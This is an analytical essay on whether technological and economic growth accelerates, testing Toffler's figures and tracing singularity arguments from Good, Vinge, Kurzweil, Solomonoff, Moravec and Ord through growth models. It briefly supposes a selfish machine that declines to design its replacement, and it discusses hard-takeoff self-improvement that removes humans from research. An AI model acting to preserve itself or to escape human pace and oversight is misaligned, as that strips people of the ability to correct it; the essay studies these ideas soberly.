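The last column is the strongest evidence against Toffler. Output per person has risen by roughly $500 a year in every decade since 1960 except the 1970s and the 2000s, and it rose by about $480 a year from 2019 to 2024. This is close to a straight line, so it doesn't accelerate even in the weak sense that the railway network did, by adding more each year than the year before.

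AI could raise growth again. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of individuals now use it every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganized their work around it. If the full 0.6 points were added to 2025's growth rate, output would grow by 2.4% a year and double in about 29 years. That would be an acceleration, but only to about half the rate Toffler took as his starting point.

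#### The French comparison

Toffler's one attempt to show economic growth speeding up compares two periods in France. Industrial production rose by 5% in the 29 years from 1910 to 1939, and by roughly 220% in the 17 years from 1948 to 1965. Annual growth therefore rose from about 0.2% to about 7%, and the doubling time fell from about 400 years to ten.

The choice of dates produces much of this contrast. The first period includes the First World War, when armies fought across much of France's industrial north, and the Depression. The second starts when France was rebuilding after the Second World War. Output can grow very quickly while factories are repairing damage and adopting methods that already work elsewhere, but only until they have caught up.

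If French industry produced as much in 1948 as in 1939, Toffler's two figures combine into a 3.4-fold increase between 1910 and 1965. That is growth of about 2.2% a year, which doubles output every 31 years. Figures covering a longer period would still show faster growth after the war than before it, but the growth rate would change by far less than a factor of forty.

The pandemic produced the same effect on a smaller scale. UK Housing Review's *Growth of real Gross Domestic Product in selected OECD countries* shows France's economy shrinking by 7.4% in 2020 and growing by 6.9% in 2021. It was still 1% smaller than in 2019, even though the 2021 figure alone looks like a return to the post-war boom. From 2010 to 2019 it had grown by an average of 1.4% a year.

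Curry points out in the Resilience essay that Toffler changes his time frame, starting in 1850 for cities and energy but concentrating on the post-war boom for the economy. Curry adds that 1970 was "almost the last moment" when anyone could make such claims about growth in the richer countries. Toffler had treated a quarter of a century of unusually strong growth as the start of an acceleration.

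### Cities and energy

Toffler counted four cities with a million or more people in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. The number doubled about every 22 years from 1850 to 1900 and every 21 years from 1900 to 1960, which is almost exactly exponential growth. If the true number in 1850 had been three instead of four, the first doubling time would have been 19 years, and growth would have slowed after 1900.

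He also quoted an estimate that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5% a year and would double within eleven years. He wrote that this would require duplicating every existing city, including a new Tokyo and a new Rome. The arithmetic is correct, but the rate was far too high to last. United Nations estimates put the urban population at about a billion in 1960. Doubling every eleven years would have raised it to 64 billion by 2026, nearly eight times the world's total population. The actual urban population is between four and five billion, so it has doubled about every thirty years.

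Urban growth also has a limit. While most people live in the countryside, cities can grow much faster than the total population as people move in. Once most people live in cities, fewer are left to move, so the urban growth rate must come closer to that of the total population.

For energy use, Toffler relied on the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who measured it in Q, the energy from burning some 33 billion tons of coal. By Bhabha's figures, people used less than half a Q per century on average from the time of Christ to 1850. The rate had reached one Q per century by 1850 and was about ten in Bhabha's day.

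Toffler concluded that half of all the energy used in the past two thousand years had been used in the last hundred. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. If consumption rose exponentially from one Q per century in 1850 to ten in 1955, people used about four Q in those 105 years. They could have used as much as nine Q before 1850. Toffler's conclusion holds only if the average before 1850 was closer to a quarter of a Q per century than to half a Q.

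Bhabha's figures show that the growth rate rose. Energy use can have grown only very slowly for most of the eighteen centuries before 1850, but it then doubled about every 32 years. The figures can't show whether growth kept accelerating after 1850, because the rates of energy use in 1850 and 1955 give only one average growth rate for the whole period.

The world now uses around 0.6 Q of energy a year, a rate of 60 Q per century. The doubling time since 1955 has therefore averaged about 27 years, slightly shorter than before. Of the trends Toffler cited, this one supports him best, but most of the speed-up came in the post-war decades. In the past ten years energy use has grown by less than 2% a year, and at that rate it takes more than 35 years to double.

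### Books and chemical elements

Toffler used the number of new books as a rough measure of the growth of knowledge. Before 1500, Europe produced at most about 1,000 titles a year. In 1950 it produced 120,000, and by 1960 it could produce 100,000 in seven and a half months, or 160,000 a year. Annual output doubled about every 65 years from 1500 to 1950, and in the 1950s it grew fast enough to double every 24 years.

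These numbers show acceleration, but a decade is a short period to compare with 450 years. The long average must combine many decades of faster and slower growth, and the 1950s followed a war that had disrupted publishing across Europe. Toffler's next figure, 1,000 titles a day in the mid-1960s, covers the whole world, so it can't extend the European series.

Later totals of published books are hard to compare with Toffler's. Anyone can now self-publish a book, and the same text may appear as a hardback, a paperback and an e-book, each with its own catalogue number.

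The chemical elements are easier to count. As the previous section showed, about one was discovered every three years after 1900, which in percentage terms was no faster than the average since Gutenberg. About 105 elements were known in 1970, and physicists had made 13 more by 2010, still about one every three years. Because more elements were already known, that was growth of only about 0.3% a year, and physicists added none in the next fifteen years.

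What counts as discovering an element has also changed. Chemists before 1900 mostly found substances they could weigh and bottle. The newest elements exist only as a few atoms made in particle accelerators, and most of those atoms decay within seconds or less. Each new element takes far more equipment and effort to discover than earlier ones did, and has far fewer uses.

### Scientific papers

Toffler took the fifteen-year doubling of scientific journals and articles as evidence that the growth of knowledge was "still rising sharply", but doubling every fifteen years is steady growth of 4.7% a year.

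Seven years before *Future Shock*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that, by most measures, science had grown exponentially since the seventeenth century, doubling every ten to fifteen years. He used this steady growth to explain why 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. Price noted that people could have said the same at almost any time in the previous three hundred years, and that the sense of living in a uniquely scientific age was not new.

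Unlike Toffler, Price expected the growth of science to follow a logistic curve and level off. The number of scientists was doubling several times faster than the population, and he argued that this could not continue. At a doubling every fifteen years, science grows a hundredfold in a century, and Price joked that another hundredfold increase would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He suspected that growth had already passed the curve's midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

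He seems to have been wrong about the timing, at least for papers. After its midpoint, a logistic curve can at most double. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz combined four large databases of publications and estimated that growth has averaged 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, which means doubling every 17.3 years. At that rate, the yearly number of papers would rise about twelvefold between 1963 and 2026.

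Their average covers periods of faster and slower growth, which they connect to events such as industrialization and the Second World War, but it is close to the fifteen years that Toffler reported. Science has neither sped up as Toffler expected nor levelled off as Price expected. Price's argument that growth must eventually slow remains sound as long as papers need human authors, but the limit may be much further away than he thought.

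Energy use after 1970 came closest to what Toffler expected, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking in any series with comparable later figures.

| Series | Toffler's claim | Did his figures show acceleration? | Outcome since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | From 8 mph to 18,000 mph, with ever shorter doublings | Yes, but across different machines | Crewed record unchanged since 1969; airliners no faster |
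| Output of OECD countries | 4.5–5% growth a year; doubling times shrinking | No, a single growth rate | Growth fell to about 2% a year |
| French industry | Up 5% in 29 years, then 220% in 17 | Yes, but from war and depression to recovery | French economy grew 1.4% a year in 2010–2019 |
| Cities | 4, 19 and then 141 cities of a million; urban population to double in 11 years | Hardly any | Urban population has doubled about every 30 years |
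| Energy | From 1 Q to 10 Q per century since 1850 | Yes, compared with the centuries before 1850 | Doubling about every 27 years since 1955, slower recently |
| Book titles | From 1,000 a year to 120,000, then 160,000 | Yes, but the last period is only a decade | No comparable count |
| Chemical elements | One discovered every three years since 1900 | Not in percentage terms | Same pace to 2010, then none in fifteen years |
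| Scientific papers | Doubling about every 15 years | No, steady exponential growth | Still close to exponential; long-run doubling time about 17 years |

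## How did singularity writers get from acceleration to a singularity?

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958), a friend and fellow mathematician of von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and how it was changing human life. Progress, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

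Ulam wrote only that sentence on the subject. Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote it as von Neumann's, but the words are Ulam's, and he didn't record which of them brought up the singularity. He gave no date and didn't mention thinking machines. In the sentence before it, he describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science.

The hyperbola 100/(100 − t) goes to infinity at t = 100, where it has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a pole. An essential singularity is different. Near one, a function of complex numbers approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and comes as close as you like to every value. If the two men meant the phrase technically, they were describing a point where the curve's past course stops being a guide. But they may have used "essential" only to mean "very important".

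Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* describes acceleration running into a limit. He argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had been kept safe by having more territory to expand into, until the room ran out in the early twentieth century. His concern was that the world had become too small for its technology, and he said explicitly that this was not a limit on technological progress itself. That concern is closer to Toffler than to later ideas about superhuman machines.

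### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician, predicted an explosion in science by reasoning about machines that could design better machines, rather than from a growth curve. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could match the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science".

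Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science, but not infinitely fast. He guessed that the date would be 1978, "for what it is worth".

I. J. Good gave the idea of an "intelligence explosion" its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. In the paper's abstract, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth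 century.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He argues that human-level AI will exist before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later one, and excludes cases where a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops the work. His argument does not use any trend in computing or economic output as a premise.

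The weak point in Good's argument is the last step. Each machine may be able to design a more intelligent one without intelligence ever rising much. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the last. However long the series continues, no machine will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and it also depends on how long each machine takes to design the next, but Good gave no figures for either.

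Good considered what might go wrong. Machine intelligence might have a limit, although he doubted it. Brains above a certain size might have organizational problems that couldn't be solved. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, in which case he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Vinge's dates

Vinge combined Good's machine with a growth curve. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites this as the earliest example in its entry for *Singularity*. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist, because a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war to hold progress back enough for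 the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years.

He listed four routes: computers might "wake up", large networks together with their users might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on improvements in hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he based his dates largely on that trend.

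Turning the curve into a date also requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs, and experts disagreed widely about that. Vinge describes a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, so that computers might be ten billion times too weak. The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would catch up in ten to forty years.

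Exponential growth makes this disagreement about the brain's computing power matter much less. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase about 50. Two estimates of the brain that differ by a factor of ten million therefore give dates only 35 years apart, 2007 and 2042, for hardware to match it. The forecast is fairly robust to mistakes about neurons, but only if the doubling continues and hardware is what's missing.

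Chalmers thinks the history of AI suggests that software is a bigger bottleneck than hardware, so hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive. Vinge partly agreed. He expected many false starts in developing the software, and thought it would succeed only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a human brain. He also described how the whole forecast might fail. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and superhuman machine intelligence would never emerge.

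Vinge put a similar worry into a formula in his notes for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. The most that software can achieve may rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, hardware that doubled every 18 months forever would give the same modest improvement in software each year, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Vinge didn't believe this was the likely outcome. He still kept to his original dates in notes for a 2010 talk (Vinge 2010), and the later date is now four years away.

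Vinge used the curve only to estimate when the machines might come. He based his argument for a runaway afterwards on the speed of thought. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can imagine the results and discard bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and would go on to create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale".

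In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a participant in an online debate objected that progress had sped up greatly from a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, even though human brains had not become faster. Something other than faster minds must have caused the acceleration, such as larger populations, writing or trade. Past acceleration is therefore poor evidence for Vinge's mechanism, which was not at work then, although faster minds might still speed up progress.

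### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil relied much more heavily on the curves. He proposed his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets it out as a chain of reasoning that starts with biology.

Kurzweil argues that evolution uses the products of one stage to create the next. DNA gave living things a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, which sped up later experiments. He sees technology as a continuation of this process, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Each stage therefore comes sooner, and the "returns", such as speed or value for money, grow exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any one method eventually runs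 out of potential, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, but in his account another method then takes over.

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and new knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available. If spending is constant, then dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now let spending grow exponentially too, as e^(nt). The equation becomes dW/dt = ce^(nt)W, so the relative growth rate is ce^(nt), which itself rises exponentially. The result is doubly exponential growth. (The solution Kurzweil prints is slightly wrong. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line, but his model does give what he says it gives.)

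The argument depends almost entirely on c, the proportional gain in knowledge from a given amount of computing, staying constant. If new ideas get harder to find, c falls. If it falls as fast as spending rises, growth is only exponential, and all the extra spending is needed to keep the growth rate from dropping. Spending on computing also can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from the whole twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, they followed an upward curve rather than a straight line. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. This is the strongest claim of acceleration, and unlike Toffler's remark about economic output, it includes doubling times for successive periods. The formula Kurzweil matched to the data implies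 a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and four months in 2100. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the formula gives a finite computing speed per dollar at every date.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), however, Kurzweil plots computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023 and calls the result "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time. He says a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is a doubling every 16 months. His 2001 formula would have given an increase of about 220,000 times. The New Republic's *The Prophet* puts the total increase at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, or a doubling every 18 months on average. So the recent pace is hardly faster than the long-run average, and it is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Kurzweil still calls this the law of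 accelerating returns, but a straight line on that chart supports only the part of the law that predicts exponential growth.

Kurzweil has kept his two best-known predictions, that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will follow around 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. The jacket of his 2024 book says a millionfold. Exponential and doubly exponential curves have no special point at any date, so 2045 must mark a threshold that Kurzweil considers important. In 2001 he listed several such thresholds, including the points at which a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain, around 2023, and of all human brains, around 2049.

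In 2024 he wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He also relied more openly on Good's idea. The New Republic quotes a passage in which he expects "stunning rates of progress" once AI developers remove humans from the process, because computers work much faster than people.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted estimate is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He repeats it in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), adding that this is about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved.

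The calculation assumes only that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The rate is then twice its 2000 level by 2010, four times by 2020, and 1,024 times by 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate. That total is too high, because the rate is lower until the end of each decade. Integrating 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100 counts the rate as it rises, and gives (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

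Kurzweil's other figures fit the same method. He says the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the first 25 years of the new century would bring 100 years of progress at that rate.

| How each decade counts | 20th century | 2000 to 2025 | 21st century |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its opening rate | 10 years | 50 years | 10,230 years |
| Continuously | 14 years | 67 years | 14,759 years |
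| At its closing rate | 20 years | 100 years | 20,460 years |

All three of his figures appear in the bottom row. The difference is not very important, because the ratio between the two centuries is 1,024 in every row.

Exponential growth is enough to produce all of this. If a quantity doubles every ten years, the amount it adds each year also doubles every ten years. Its relative growth rate stays at 6.9% a year, and it multiplies by 1,024 in the twentieth century and again in the twenty-first. The second century therefore brings about a thousand times as much absolute progress as the first, even though the percentage growth is the same. Kurzweil also believed that the doubling time was shrinking, but he didn't need this to reach the 20,000-year figure, and including it would have made the figure larger.

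The assumption that the rate doubles every decade is much shakier than the arithmetic. Kurzweil measures the rate by how often "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, occur, so it depends on which changes someone chooses to count. In the 2001 essay he wrote that such a shift took a century or two by the year 1000, and a few years by his own day. Suppose it took three years in 2000. If the time had halved in every decade of the twentieth century, a shift would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900, far longer than the century or two he gave for the year 1000. Going from two centuries to three years takes only about six halvings, so on his own figures the rate could have doubled every decade for at most about sixty years before 2000. Yet he extended the doubling a hundred years into the future.

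### Three meanings of "singularity"

These writers use "singularity" to mean several different events. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Chalmers divides the uses of the word slightly differently and includes a literal infinity among its meanings.

A singularity can mean a time after which people can no longer foresee what will happen. This is the natural reading of Ulam's sentence. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet, Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that he called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Nothing has to become infinite, as Vinge explained in his 2005 notes. Growth doesn't have to be super-exponential either, since a single invention could make the future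 unforeseeable.

A singularity can also be an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design better machines. This is Good's idea, and Chalmers treats it as the core meaning of the term. Vinge accepted it as the cause of his limit to prediction. In a 2001 interview quoted by the science-fiction dictionary, he said he and von Neumann agreed that progress could make the future unknowable, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans. Such an explosion can be enormous and still level off when it reaches the limits of physics.

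Finally, a singularity can be a vertical asymptote, with speed or intelligence going to infinity at a finite date. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff derived one in a 1985 article, and Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and AI systems that match human researchers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that known physics rules out the infinite part, though he thinks the process might still push speed and intelligence far beyond human levels.

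Kurzweil has repeatedly denied that progress will reach a vertical asymptote, though people often assume he believes it will. *Machines of Loving Grace*, for example, explains the name "singularity" by a function that has "shot off toward infinity", then attributes to him an exponential trend, which has no vertical asymptote. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and he said much the same in 2005. In 2024 he called the word a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence. His Singularity is therefore a limit to prediction too, but a weaker one than Vinge's, because he thinks people can already say meaningful things about what lies beyond it and will understand it better as they become more intelligent.

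Kurzweil denies that growth will become infinite, so his curve has no vertical asymptote to single out a date. He wrote in 2005 that growth would look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century, but this is the illusion that Kelly described, in which the date when growth looks vertical depends on where the chart ends.

### Why these writers did not stop at future shock

Toffler expected a breakdown if change became too fast for the people producing it. Good and Vinge expected that people would stop producing it, so human limits would no longer slow it. In Good's account, human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

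Vinge thought something like future shock would happen if the Singularity failed to arrive. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote in 1993, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Others kept the two ideas closer together. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the science-fiction dictionary, a character defines Singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort of keeping up "will overwhelm us", which is almost exactly Toffler's forecast.

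In 2001, Kurzweil took up Toffler's question, asking whether there was a point at which humans could not think fast enough to keep up. He answered that for "unenhanced humans" there clearly was. His solution is to enhance them, and in 2024 he wrote that people will improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt as the change comes.

This works only if the enhancements come in time. According to the jacket of the same book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, but people will be able to connect their brains directly to it only by 2045. For about a decade, ordinary people would have to live with superintelligent machines while relying on the brains they have now. Toffler's worry seems to apply to those years at least as well as it did to 1970.

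Vinge also rejected Toffler's hope that the public could slow technology down. He argued that every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he thought people could still influence how the change began. In 2005 he contrasted a "soft takeoff" lasting years with a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about the hard one. He favoured research on linking people with computers, partly because it might let researchers keep up with events as runaway change approached.

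## Does growth that keeps speeding up have to reach a vertical asymptote?

No, a quantity can outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date. It reaches a vertical asymptote only if its level feeds back into its growth strongly enough. If the feedback works in steps, the steps must also get shorter fast enough.

### Growth as a power of the level

The exponential and the simplest hyperbola are both cases of the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level, k is a positive constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling the level doubles the yearly increase for the exponential, where r is 1, and quadruples it for the hyperbola, where r is 2.

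A small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the equation's whole solution curve.

| Exponent | Solution | Relative growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r)) | Falls |
| r equal to 1 | A(t) = A₀e^(kt) | Constant |
| r above 1 | A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) − (r−1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)) | Rises without limit |

For r below 1, the level eventually grows like a power of time, for example linearly when r is 0 and as the square of time when r is ½. For r above 1, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date t* = A₀^(1−r)/(k(r−1)). The level is a negative power of the bracket, so it goes to infinity at that date.

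The formula simplifies to t* = 1/(g(r−1)) when written in terms of the starting growth rate, g = kA₀^(r−1). Something that now grows by 1% a year would reach its asymptote in 100 years if r is 2, 200 years if r is 1.5, and 1,000 years if r is 1.1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) points out that the asymptote moves further into the future as r approaches 1 but disappears only when r reaches 1.

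Ordinary assumptions can produce an exponent above 1. Ord describes recent models of AI research, adapted from economics, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and the research workforce consists of AI systems. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce. The exponent is then r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much progress extra researchers add after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and efficiency has a vertical asymptote. If λ stays at 0.8 but β is 1, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

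### Between exponential and singular growth

In this family of equations, all super-exponential growth is singular. But that is a result of assuming a power of A, and nothing guarantees that feedback takes this form. Ord therefore considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A). A small gain now takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), integrated from A₀ to infinity.

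If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote at t*. If the integral is infinite, the curve never gets there. (The function f must also stay positive all the way up, or the climb stalls.)

If A grows at the rate f(A) = kA log A, using natural logarithms and a starting level A₀ above 1, its relative growth rate is k log A. This rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach level A increases with log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. A therefore stays finite at every finite time, and its curve has no vertical asymptote. Log A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially, as A₀^(e^(kt)).

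The next table compares six growth laws that all start at level 1 and grow by 1% a year at first. The third uses 1 + log A, a form from Moravec's notes, instead of log A, which is zero at level 1.

| dA/dt | Year it reaches level 1,000 | Growth rate at that level, % a year | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01A^0.5 | 6,125 | 0.03 | None |
| 0.01A | 691 | 1 | None |
| 0.01A(1 + log A) | 207 | 7.9 | None |
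| 0.01A^1.1 | 499 | 2 | Year 1,000 |
| 0.01A^1.5 | 194 | 32 | Year 200 |
| 0.01A² | 99.9 | 1,000 | Year 100 |

The doubly exponential curve reaches 1,000 almost three centuries before the curve with an exponent of 1.1, which has an asymptote at year 1,000. By year 500, the doubly exponential curve has reached a 65-digit number and the other has reached 1,024. The curve with the asymptote catches up only in an immeasurably small fraction of the last second before year 1,000. So growth without an asymptote isn't necessarily slow or safe, and whether a curve has one may not matter at levels that anything could reach.

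The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the factor 1 + log A restores the asymptote. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which still has no asymptote. Ord describes an infinite family of such functions, each closer than the last to growth that reaches an asymptote.

According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the A log A form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, partly because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This reason is weaker than it seems, because a doubly exponential curve also passes every finite limit, so a finite world rules out both curves in the long run.

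A better reason is that the form has a natural interpretation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible but notes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of the gap.

### Machines that speed up their own design

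Chalmers credits the idea of runaway growth in computing speed to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Yudkowsky's short version, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

Solomonoff's own model also includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machines. Then

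dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

In the first equation, spending enlarges the community faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a at (ln 2)/4, so the cost halves every four years with human researchers alone and every two years once machines have doubled the community. With c and x both starting at 1, the two equations combine into dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2. The c² term eventually dominates, so the model behaves like the power law with r = 2 and has a vertical asymptote for any positive spending.

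If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c goes to infinity after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. (Solomonoff's published figures are about a tenth of a year higher.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper.

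Solomonoff remarked that an infinite number of computer scientists was "a bit high" and settled for a hundredfold increase in those 11 years. He imagined a century of discoveries, from relativity to the laser, being made in a single year, and called this the magnitude of "future shock" to expect. He also identified the weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. This had so far required radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and he had only faith that more would be discovered.

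In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec tested how quickly computing power must rise with knowledge to produce a vertical asymptote. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. If computers produce the knowledge, power then follows a hyperbola, which has a vertical asymptote. But he judged the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computing. If power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth over time is exponential and has no vertical asymptote, but the asymptote returns if power rises as the square of knowledge.

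The same border appears in the series of design times. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) years in total, or about 3.3. If it is only n times as fast, they take 2(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) years, a sum that grows without limit. The machines' speed would then grow exponentially, and they would get through more than 12,000 generations in twenty years and some three billion trillion in a century, but not infinitely many in any finite time. Ord reports that Moravec eventually placed the border at machines whose speed rises roughly as n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on.

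### Feedback that comes in steps

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back into growth immediately. Real feedback takes time, because a better AI system can't help design its successor until someone has built and trained it. Even in the simple doubling model, the machines' speed would become infinite after about 2.9 years rather than four if each gain took effect at once.

Ord's main argument is that these delays determine whether an asymptote is possible. He compares them to the delay when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. At a distance of 30 metres, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the howl gets louder in steps. Steps that short hardly matter, but steps in AI research can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

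Suppose the generation time is fixed at one year and each turn of the loop adds A² to the level, A. If A starts at 1, the solution to the matching differential equation, dA/dt = A², goes to infinity after exactly one year, while the stepped version has reached 2.

| Year | Level | Doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
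| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 34 days |
| 6 | About 10.7 trillion | 17 days |

The doubling time roughly halves every year and approaches zero, so this growth is super-exponential. Yet it has no vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of turns happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Replacing A² with any faster-growing function doesn't change this.

The doubling time here is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per turn. It shrinks if turns get shorter or produce more doublings, but only shorter turns can produce an asymptote. So even if Toffler had been right that doubling times were shrinking, and they kept shrinking towards zero, the curve would not necessarily have an asymptote.

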